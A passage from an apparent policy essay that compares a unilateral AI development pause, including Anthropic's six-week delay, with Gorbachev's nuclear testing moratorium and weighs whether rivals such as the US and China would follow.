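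A lone AI pause could therefore do some good even if nobody matched it, provided that the company or country used the time well. The Soviet halt, by contrast, did little directly for Soviet security, and most of its value depended on what other people thought of it. A short AI pause would persuade few people. Even the first five months of Gorbachev's halt were a weak signal, and Anthropic's six weeks, with smaller experiments continuing, are a weaker one to rivals, though Amodei presents the delay as a safety measure.

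Irving's plan limits the loss by letting the company resume if nobody follows. In March 1986 Gorbachev made a similar threat to resume testing, but then renewed his halt. An AI company that, like Gorbachev, wanted to win over outsiders might find it just as awkward to resume when its own deadline passed.

A pause also needs another party that wants to match it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries could restrain themselves without trust, as long as each was confident enough that the other was doing the same. Reagan kept refusing to stop testing even after Gorbachev offered to allow inspectors, which shows that such confidence may not be enough. If Trump means what he said in Shenzhen, better monitoring of Chinese data centres would not persuade him to join a pause either. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans think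 AI is moving too fast. A company or country that paused might therefore find more support among voters and in Congress, as Gorbachev's halt did in the House of Representatives.
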